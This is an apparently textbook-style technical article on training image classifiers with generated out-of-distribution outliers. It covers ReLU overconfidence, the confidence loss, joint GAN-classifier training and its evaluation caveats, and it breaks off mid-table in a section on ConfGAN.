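# Training neural-network classifiers on generated out-of-distribution data

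## Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and the loss that penalises it

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of K classes. A digit classifier has ten classes, and it will return one of the ten for any image of the right size, including a photograph of a dog. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising such inputs, so that a system can refuse them or pass them to a person. One family of methods trains the classifier on unfamiliar inputs generated by a second model, using an objective that penalises high confidence on them.

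In-distribution (ID) data are inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution and are usually images that show none of the K classes. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) distinguish far-OOD from near-OOD data for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, are far-OOD. Images from CIFAR-100, which are the same kind of photograph as CIFAR-10 but show different classes, are near-OOD and probably harder to detect.

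### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network computes one real number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(k|x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The largest, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Because this dependence is exponential, multiplying all three logits by five raises the confidence to 0.993.

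Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log P(y|x)$ over training inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$. Write $p_{in}(x)$ for the density of ID data and $q(k|x)$ for the true probability of class $k$ given $x$. With unlimited data the quantity to minimise is

$$\int p_{in}(x) \sum_k q(k|x)\,\bigl[-\log P(k|x)\bigr]\,dx$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the loss is minimised only when $P$ equals $q$. But the integral is weighted by $p_{in}(x)$, so where that density is zero, $P$ can take any value without changing the loss. The network still produces an output there, which depends on its architecture and fitted weights.

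Training also steadily pushes the network towards large logits on the training data. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence on them. The objective has no term that penalises the network for becoming confident on inputs outside the training data as well.

### Why ReLU networks grow more confident with distance

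Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem gets worse without limit in ReLU networks, a very common type. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, applies the activation function $\max(0, t)$, so it passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. If the set of units that are on is fixed, the network reduces to an affine function $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a matrix and $a$ a vector. The input space therefore splits into finitely many convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

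As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a region and return, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay. There the logit of class $k$ is a linear function of $\alpha$, $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by gaps that grow linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence tends to 1.

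Suppose the three logits along some ray are $0.3\alpha$, $0.1\alpha$ and 0. The confidence rises from 0.39, close to a guess, at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.84 at $\alpha = 10$ and above 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$, although the input has not become any more similar to the winning class.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided the rows of $V$ differ from one another in the outer regions, as they do in practically any trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not prevent the overconfidence, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note.

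Their experiments suggest that the restriction does little to prevent overconfidence. They multiplied images of uniform noise by a constant until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but after the researchers projected the pixel values back into range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Even on inputs that were not deliberately scaled to raise confidence, their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise, compared with 0.95 on its own test set.

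Those networks date from 2018, and later work has changed the theory somewhat. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) showed that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded everywhere. Their proof covers regression with squared error, and a classifier with bounded outputs can still be highly confident. In a ten-class problem, a logit gap of 10 between the top class and the other nine already gives more than 99.9% confidence. In September 2026, *Exactness at Inference* still treated the endless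 continuation of a network's outermost piece as the mechanism behind confident errors on out-of-distribution inputs.

### Detection by threshold

The simplest detector accepts an input as ID if the classifier's confidence is at least a threshold $\delta$, and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this as the baseline for the field in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise. (It used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that behaves similarly for large inputs.) That figure makes no sense as a probability of being right, but confidence was still useful for ranking inputs because real digits tended to score even higher.

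AUROC measures the ranking as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. For example, if three ID images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images have 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40, the ID image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. Chance is 50%, and the digit classifier in the noise test reached 90%.

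FPR95 and TNR95 measure a detector at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at that threshold, and TNR95 is the share rejected. The two sum to 100%, so papers report one or the other. For example, if 19 of 20 ID images have a confidence of 0.70 or more, the threshold is 0.70. If 15 of 50 OOD images also reach 0.70, FPR95 is 30% and TNR95 is 70%.

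A network can have a decent AUROC but a poor FPR95. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85% against house numbers, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers (the FPR95).

### Calibration is a different property

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 about 80 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

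$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other 40 fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

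ECE uses ID data only, and a classifier can easily have a good ECE but detect OOD images badly, or the reverse. Suppose a network has confidence 0.80 on every ID image, is correct on 80% of them, and has confidence 0.99 on every OOD image. Its ECE and its AUROC for separating ID from OOD images by confidence are both zero. A second network has confidence 0.60 on every ID image, is correct on 95% of them, and has confidence 0.40 on every OOD image. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 35%.

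Calibration and detection are separate because detection depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other; FPR95 is then equal too. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for miscalibration, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out ID data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change accuracy. In a two-class problem it also preserves the order of the confidences, so it can lower the ECE without changing AUROC or FPR95.

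### The confidence loss

To change how the network behaves on OOD inputs, the objective needs a term that depends on them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, introduced the one that much of the later work builds on. Given some outlier distribution with density $p_{out}$, the confidence loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[-\log P(y|x)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{out}\bigl[KL(U\,\|\,P(\cdot|x))\bigr]$$

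$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each class probability $1/K$, and $\beta > 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$KL(U\,\|\,P) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{1/K}{P(k|x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ is uniform. If $P$ assigns a probability of 0.91 to one of ten classes and 0.01 to each of the other nine, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.91) + 0.9 × ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.22 + 2.07, or about 1.85 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

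Nearly all of the penalty comes from the nine small probabilities, because $U$ is the first argument of the divergence. Reducing them from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the penalty to about 6.0, and it grows without limit as they approach zero. If the arguments were reversed, the divergence could never exceed ln 10, about 2.3. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $P(k|x) - 1/K$, so in the example a training step lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.09.

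### What the ideal classifier does

Suppose the network could take any value at each input independently, with unlimited data. Then the best $P$ can be worked out one input at a time. Collecting the terms of the loss that involve a given $x$, and dropping constants, leaves

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log P(k|x), \qquad w_k = p_{in}(x)\,q(k|x) + \frac{\beta\,p_{out}(x)}{K}$$

The probabilities must sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier for that constraint makes $w_k / P(k|x)$ the same for every class, so $P$ is proportional to $w$. The weights sum to $p_{in}(x) + \beta p_{out}(x)$, which gives

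$$P(y|x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,q(y|x) + \beta\,p_{out}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + \beta\,p_{out}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same result in slightly different notation. The ideal output is a weighted mean of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, with weights that depend on how common ID data and outliers are at that input. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the density of outliers.

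Take three classes with $q$ = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), equal densities and $\beta = 1$. The top class gets (0.90 + 1/3)/2, about 0.62, and the others about 0.19 each. Other ratios of the two densities give:

| $\beta p_{out} / p_{in}$ | Ideal output |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| 0.1 | (0.85, 0.08, 0.08) |
| 1 | (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) |
| 10 | (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) |

The top class is the same in every row because the formula adds an equal amount to each class and then divides by a common factor, which keeps the classes in the same order. In the ideal case, the penalty therefore does not reduce accuracy, however badly the outliers are chosen.

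This loss can worsen calibration. At an input where the two densities are equal, the classifier is right on 90% of the ID data but reports a confidence of 0.62. More data would not remove this 28-point gap, because minimising the loss produces it wherever outliers overlap with the real data. Where they do not overlap, $P$ equals $q$ and there is no gap. A real network that starts out overconfident might even become better calibrated when the loss lowers its confidence, so the net effect on ECE has to be measured.

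Under this loss, low confidence can also result from either an OOD input or an ambiguous ID input, and the output does not distinguish them. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with one-euro coins, which have a national side and a side common to all issuing countries. A classifier that predicts the issuing country should give a uniform distribution on the common side, because that side carries no information about the country. If the outliers are poker chips, it should give a uniform distribution on those too. The ID coin and the OOD chip then both get a confidence of exactly $1/K$. An extra output reserved for outliers would separate them.

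### Models that can generate outliers

The formula takes $p_{out}$ as given, but in practice training needs samples from it. These can come from large collections of real images or from a generative model. Three kinds of generative model recur in this literature.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They optimise

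$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\bigr]$$

in alternating steps: $D$ improves at telling real from generated, then $G$ changes so that $D$ fails more often. If this goes well the generator reproduces the training distribution. That is the wrong target for making outliers, so anyone who uses a GAN for this purpose has to alter the objective.

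An autoencoder also has two parts, but both are trained towards the same goal. An encoder compresses an image into a short vector, a decoder rebuilds the image from it, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a plausible new image. To generate outliers, one can move a vector away from those of real images and decode the result. This is useful because a small step in latent space can change the content of an image in ways that a small change to its pixels would not.

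A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual corruption of an image by noise. Training adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to real images and fits a network to predict that noise from the corrupted images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Many such models accept a text prompt or a vector that steers the result. Organisations with large computing budgets have already trained them on very broad collections of images, so a pretrained model can generate things absent from the classifier's training set. However, each image requires many passes through a large network.

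### Where the outliers should go

Noise is the easiest outlier to generate. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise and penalised the largest log-probability on it, a penalty closely related to the confidence loss. On CIFAR-10 the test error stayed at 8.87%. Mean confidence on fresh noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and on house numbers it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100 images it barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.761. However, when they searched near each noise image for the variant the classifier was most confident about, mean confidence rose to 0.985.

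The effect of the penalty spreads beyond the samples because a network shares its weights across all inputs, but it does not spread everywhere. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why uniform noise is of limited use, even though it has positive density at every possible image and so in theory covers the whole space. An ideal discriminator between ID data and uniform noise ranks inputs in the same order as the density $p_{in}$, and they think it unreasonable to expect that learning to distinguish some natural images from noise will teach a network much about other natural images.

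Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane, with 100 outliers from a square 100 units wide, and it stayed overconfident near the real data. With 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide, closer to the data, it was confident only on the labelled region, and its confidence stayed low across the rest of the larger square. The larger square has about six times the area, so in two dimensions six times as many points would cover it just as densely. A CIFAR-10 image, however, has 3,072 pixel values, and allowing each just two settings already gives about $10^{925}$ images, almost all of them noise. Sampling that space evenly is hopeless, so whoever builds a generator must pick a tiny part of it to cover without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up once the classifier is in use.

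## Training a GAN and a classifier together in input space

Lee and colleagues altered a GAN so that its generator produces images at the edge of the ID data. They trained the GAN and the classifier together, so each one's updates depend on the current state of the other.

### The case for outliers near the data

Lee and colleagues chose to train on outliers close to the data largely because of an experiment with two classes in a plane. They drew each class from a Gaussian distribution and used a network with two hidden layers of 500 units. Training with a hundred outliers from a narrow square around the data kept the network's confidence low everywhere away from the data, while training with a hundred from a wide square did not. They took this as a sign that low confidence at the boundary of the data spreads outwards, though they expected that more points from the wide square would also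 have worked.

The two runs differed in density as well as in distance. In the second run, only about 16 of the 100 outliers fell in the region where the first run had all 100. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of outliers works better when they are nearby, but it is weaker evidence about whether distant ones are also necessary. The propagation probably has limits. The plotted region reached 2.5 times as far from the centre as the narrow square. If the units were ReLUs, as in the paper's other toy experiment, the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that confidence would rise again at some greater distance in almost every direction.

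A test on images suggests the same. Lee and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on SVHN with the confidence loss, each with a different set of outliers, and measured how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. Outliers from TinyImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet photographs, with 200 classes) and LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene) helped more than synthetic noise. The photographs are closer than noise to SVHN's pictures of house numbers, but also far more varied, and the test does not separate the effects of these two differences.

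### The joint objective

An ordinary GAN moves its generator towards the ID distribution. To stop it at the edge, Lee and colleagues added the penalty from the confidence loss to the GAN objective:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x))\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_G$ is the average over generated images, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. The KL term is large where the classifier is confident, so minimising it moves the generated images away from those regions, while the GAN terms move them towards the data. If the classifier is confident mainly on ID images, the two effects balance somewhere around the edge of the ID data.

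To justify the first term, the paper approximates the density $p_{in}(x)$ by $\exp(KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x)))$. This approximation is loose. An ambiguous ID image can have a high density but a low divergence, and an OOD image on which the classifier is overconfident has a density close to zero but a high divergence. The method is meant to correct the classifier on exactly these OOD images.

Adding the classifier's cross-entropy gives the joint objective:

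$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y|x)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x))\bigr]$$

The first two terms are the confidence loss, with generated images as the outliers. The last three are the altered GAN loss. The KL term belongs to both losses, so $\beta$ controls how strongly the classifier is penalised for confidence on outliers and also, as Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) note in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, how close the generated samples lie to the boundary of the ID data.

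Lee and colleagues tested the generator separately on two small problems. On a mixture of two Gaussians, an ordinary GAN produced points in the dense middle of the data, while the altered one produced points around the edge. On MNIST, the altered GAN's images looked less like digits than the ordinary GAN's, though some were new digit-like shapes. In both tests, the classifier was fixed and had already learned to be unsure about outliers from another source: points from a square 20 units wide in the first and Gaussian noise in the second. The tests therefore show what the generator produces when guided by a classifier that is already unsure about outliers, whereas in joint training the classifier must learn this alongside the generator.

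### The three updates in each round

The training algorithm repeats three steps. Each step draws a fresh batch of $M$ random vectors $z_i$, which the generator turns into images.

1. The discriminator step also draws $M$ real images $x_i$. It moves the discriminator's weights up the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[\log D(x_i) + \log(1 - D(G(z_i)))\bigr]$$

2. The generator step holds the discriminator and classifier fixed. It moves the generator's weights down the gradient of

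$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z_i))) + \beta\,KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|G(z_i)))\bigr]$$

3. The classifier step draws $M$ labelled real images and holds the generator fixed. It moves the classifier's weights down the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y_i|x_i) + \beta\,KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|G(z_i)))\bigr]$$

In the second step, the gradient of the KL term passes back through the classifier to the pixels of the generated image, and from there to the generator's weights. The gradient at the pixels indicates which changes to the image would lower the classifier's confidence. The classifier's own weights stay fixed during this step.

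In a three-class problem with $\beta = 1$, a generated image might have $D = 0.3$ and a classifier output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The divergence is then 0.51, so the image contributes log 0.7 + 0.51, or about 0.15, to the generator's loss. The generator can reduce this by making the image more realistic or by moving it to where the classifier is less sure. If the third step used the same image, it would lower the classifier's top logit in proportion to 0.8 − 1/3, or about 0.47. Moving the image to where the classifier is less sure and updating the classifier therefore both reduce the same divergence.

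After training, only the classifier is needed. Detection is the usual threshold on confidence.

### The claim that training must converge

Lee and colleagues state that the algorithm lowers the objective monotonically and is therefore guaranteed to converge. The algorithm's first step contradicts this because it updates the discriminator by gradient ascent on the objective.

The claim is partly right about the generator and classifier steps. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each of these updates lowers the whole objective, because the terms it leaves out do not depend on the network being updated. The argument would mostly hold if the discriminator never changed, but it changes in every round, and its updates can raise the objective enough to cancel the decreases from the other two networks.

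Alternating gradient steps can cycle forever instead of converging, even in a problem with two numbers. Let $g$ minimise and $d$ maximise the product $gd$, whose only equilibrium is $g = d = 0$. Each round takes a gradient step of size 1 for $d$, which adds $g$ to it, and then one for $g$, which subtracts the new $d$ from it. Starting from $(g, d) = (1, 0)$, the pair moves through (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1), then returns to (1, 0) in the sixth round. A step size of 0.1 lengthens the cycle to about 63 rounds but doesn't end it.

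This shows that the paper's argument doesn't establish convergence, but not that the real algorithm cycles. Random batches weaken the argument further, since a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the full dataset. The published detection figures don't depend on the convergence claim, because the researchers trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and reported the best test result. Someone without OOD test images would still have to decide when to stop training.

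### What the shared penalty leaves to teach

The generator also minimises the KL term, so it moves towards images the classifier is already unsure about. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the samples as images that produce high uncertainty in the classifier and so lie on the boundary. But the classifier learns little from such images. If its output is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the penalty pushes the top logit down in proportion to 0.07. If its output is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the push is proportional to 0.65, almost ten times as large.

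The paper's argument for why samples end up on the boundary has the same difficulty, because it assumes that the classifier already gives a uniform output on every OOD input, and such a classifier doesn't need to be trained on the samples. Under that assumption, the KL term is about zero for any OOD sample, so only the GAN terms affect where the samples go, and they pull the samples towards the data.

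It is possible to work out what an ideal generator would do against a fixed classifier. For a generator with density $p_G$, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p_{in}(x)/(p_{in}(x) + p_G(x))$. With that discriminator, the generator's loss is lowest when $\log(1 - D(x)) + \beta\,KL(x)$ has the same value $\lambda$ at every point where it puts samples, writing $KL(x)$ for the divergence at $x$. Otherwise it could lower its loss by moving samples from a costly point to a cheaper one. Solving for $p_G$ gives, wherever ID data occur,

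$$p_G(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{e^{\beta\,KL(x) - \lambda} - 1}$$

So the ideal generator copies the ID data, giving more weight to images the classifier is less sure about. Suppose that 90% of ID images are clear, with the classifier output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a divergence of 1.98, and 10% are ambiguous, with the output (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and a divergence of 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda \approx -0.10$ because $p_G$ must integrate to one. About 87% of the generated images are then copies of ambiguous ID images, 13% are copies of clear ones, and none are OOD. An image outside the data would add at least zero to the generator's loss, since the best discriminator gives $D = 0$ there and the KL term is never negative, while each copy adds −0.10.

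Without the ambiguous images, the ideal generator would put most of its samples outside the data, provided that the classifier was uniform somewhere in that region. But nothing would keep those samples close to the data, because the best discriminator gives $D = 0$ at every distance. Samples are drawn towards the edge of the data only when the discriminator is imperfect and its output falls gradually as images become less realistic.

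Real generators are far from this ideal, and their errors may be what makes the method useful. A generator that lags behind the classifier will produce images on which the classifier is still confident, and the third step then corrects the classifier on those images. Lee and colleagues also tried the confidence loss with samples from an ordinary GAN, trained beforehand to imitate the ID data. This often improved detection, and they suggest that such a GAN generalises imperfectly and produces a few samples at the low-density edge. The altered GAN did better in every comparison, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of altering the GAN, because the ordinary GAN was also fixed while the altered one kept changing during the classifier's training.

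### Detection results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For the main experiments, Lee and colleagues used a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, and a VGGNet, a plain image classifier, with ten convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained some classifiers on CIFAR-10 and others on SVHN. They then tested how well each classifier rejected images from the other dataset and 10,000 images each from TinyImageNet and LSUN, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

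The table gives TNR95 in per cent. In the "real outliers" column, the SVHN classifier used CIFAR-10 images as training outliers, and the CIFAR-10 classifier used SVHN images. Entries marked "seen" are results on the dataset that supplied the classifier's training outliers. The last column adds the pull-away term, which spreads out the generated samples.

| ID data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | Real outliers | Joint training | Joint, with pull-away term |
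| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (seen) | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (seen) | 25.4 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 | 49.1 |

With LSUN as the OOD data, joint training raised TNR95 from 46.3% to 98.9% for SVHN and from 14.0% to 39.1% for CIFAR-10, with almost no change in classification accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted about 61% of LSUN images.

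Joint training uses only ID data, yet the paper says it outperformed the confidence loss with real outliers. The table supports this only for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers was about one point ahead of the jointly trained one on both unseen datasets.

Joint training also worked well with ODIN, a better detector introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises confidence, then applies the threshold. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a jointly trained network with the plain threshold usually beat an ordinary network with ODIN, and adding ODIN to the jointly trained network helped further.

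The AUROC figures need more caution. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 46.6% against SVHN and 40.7% against LSUN. Both are below chance, so the OOD images usually received the higher confidence. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 85% against SVHN, and an AlexNet (an older, shallower design) reached 71.0% in Lee and colleagues' own experiments. Rounding may have lowered the figures. If the computer stores the confidence for many ID and OOD images as exactly 1, and the evaluation counts ties as errors, AUROC falls although TNR95 hardly changes. The confidence loss would then raise AUROC partly by breaking the ties, which may explain some of the rise in the LSUN figure from 40.7% to 75.1% under joint training.

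### Why house numbers did not help the CIFAR-10 classifier

Training with SVHN outliers raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's TNR95 on other SVHN images from 13.7% to 99.8%. TNR95 fell by about four points on TinyImageNet and LSUN. Lee and colleagues think the drop occurred because SVHN does not effectively cover the other OOD datasets.

The confidence loss constrains the classifier only where ID data or outliers occur. SVHN images all show digits, usually on plain backgrounds, so a network can separate them from animals and vehicles by features that don't help it identify a bedroom photograph as OOD. Once the network gives a uniform output whenever those features appear, the penalty is almost zero and does little to change the output on other images. A bedroom photograph shares edges, textures and lighting with the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the network still treats it as ID data.

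With the datasets swapped, the same loss worked almost perfectly on every test set. The ID data were now house numbers, a narrow set, and the outliers were more varied, with ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The easiest way to separate the two is probably to recognise house numbers, and a classifier that is confident only when an image contains a digit will also have low confidence on bedrooms and noise.

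Training on a narrow set of outliers can make a classifier worse at detecting other kinds. When Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with AlexNet, training on SVHN outliers lowered the AUROC for detecting Gaussian noise from 49.6% to 13.5%. The network had become more confident on noise than on most of its test images. This is a good reason to use outliers that adapt to the ID data, and Lee and colleagues used a jointly trained generator to produce them.

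### Spreading the samples with the pull-away term

A generator can satisfy its loss by producing nearly the same image again and again. To counter this, one could add the entropy of the generator's distribution to the objective, but a GAN provides samples without providing their density, so nobody can compute the entropy directly. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a substitute from earlier work on GANs, the pull-away term:

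$$PT = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}^2$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the $i$-th and $j$-th generated images in a batch, treated as vectors of pixel values. The term is the average squared cosine over all pairs. If a batch of three contains two identical images and a third at right angles to both, one pair contributes 1 and the other two contribute 0, so the term is 1/3. Three identical images would give 1. Minimising the term pushes the images in the batch apart.

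With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the term raised TNR95 by about ten points on both TinyImageNet and LSUN. On SVHN it lowered TNR95 from 25.4% to 13.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's, but raised AUROC from 66.8% to 69.5%. With SVHN as ID data, the scores were already high and rose by between one and two points. Lee and colleagues called the gains "relatively marginal (or controversial)" and, since the term also complicates training, left it as an option.

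The cosine is a flawed measure of variety because it compares pixels, so two pictures of the same object in different positions count as different, and because it compares only images within a batch. It can prevent the generator from repeating one image without making it cover every part of the edge.

### Tuning on the test distributions

Lee and colleagues chose the combination of $\beta$ (from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1), batch size (64 or 128) and learning rate (one of three values) that gave the lowest detection error on 1,000 random images from each OOD dataset. They reported the best test result for each method.

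The generator's training included no real OOD images, but the settings depended on the same OOD datasets used in the tests. The most important setting is $\beta$, which affects where the synthetic outliers lie and how strongly the classifier responds to them. Someone deploying a classifier cannot choose $\beta$ this way without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The TNR95 of 39.1% is therefore an estimate of what joint training could achieve with some knowledge of the OOD data, and a deployed system would probably do worse.

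The procedure also favoured the methods with a penalty over the ordinary baseline. The grid contains 21 × 2 × 3 = 126 combinations, but $\beta$ has no effect on plain cross-entropy training, so the baseline has only six distinct settings. A search over 126 candidates is more likely to find one that scores well by chance, and reporting the best test result adds to this advantage. The advantage alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points on LSUN, but it could account for some of the smaller differences, such as the one or two points from the pull-away term on SVHN, particularly as the tables don't report the spread over repeated runs.

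Another doubt concerns the OOD images. The ODIN paper released versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and later researchers found that the shrinking had left artifacts. *CSI* (2020) reports artificial noise from faulty resizing in these versions and uses corrected ones alongside them. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also describes unintended artifacts in them. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested the effect by shrinking the original LSUN images with several interpolation methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps single pixels without averaging their neighbours, came closest to the released version, and existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates on images shrunk this way.

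Lee and colleagues describe their two datasets in much the same terms, so their classifiers may have detected partly the resizing and partly the unfamiliar scenes. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Joint training gained 25 points on LSUN and 21 on TinyImageNet, both of which were shrunk, but only 12 on SVHN, which is supplied at 32 by 32 pixels. With the pull-away term, the gains were 35, 31 and about zero. Generated images often have small pixel-level irregularities, and a classifier that learned to be unsure about those might also be unsure about badly resized photographs. These results are not enough to confirm that explanation, because SVHN also differs from the other two datasets in content.

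### ConfGAN and the reversed generator

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) reverses the generator's side of the shared penalty. In its method, ConfGAN, the classifier still minimises its confidence on generated images, but the generator maximises it, so that the classifier trains on the images it has most to learn from. Hein and colleagues similarly searched around each noise image for the variant on which the classifier was most confident, but ConfGAN uses a trained generator instead of a separate search for each image.

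Four candidate images illustrate the difference in a three-class problem with $\beta = 1$: a typical ID image, an ambiguous one, a realistic photograph of an object from none of the classes, and pure noise. The classifier outputs (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for the ambiguous image and a confident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for each of the others. The "sum" column is the GAN term plus the divergence, and the "difference" column is the GAN term minus the divergence.

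| Candidate image | $D$ | $\log(1-D)$ | $KL(U\,\|\,P)$ | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical ID image | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.98 | 1.29 | −2.67 |
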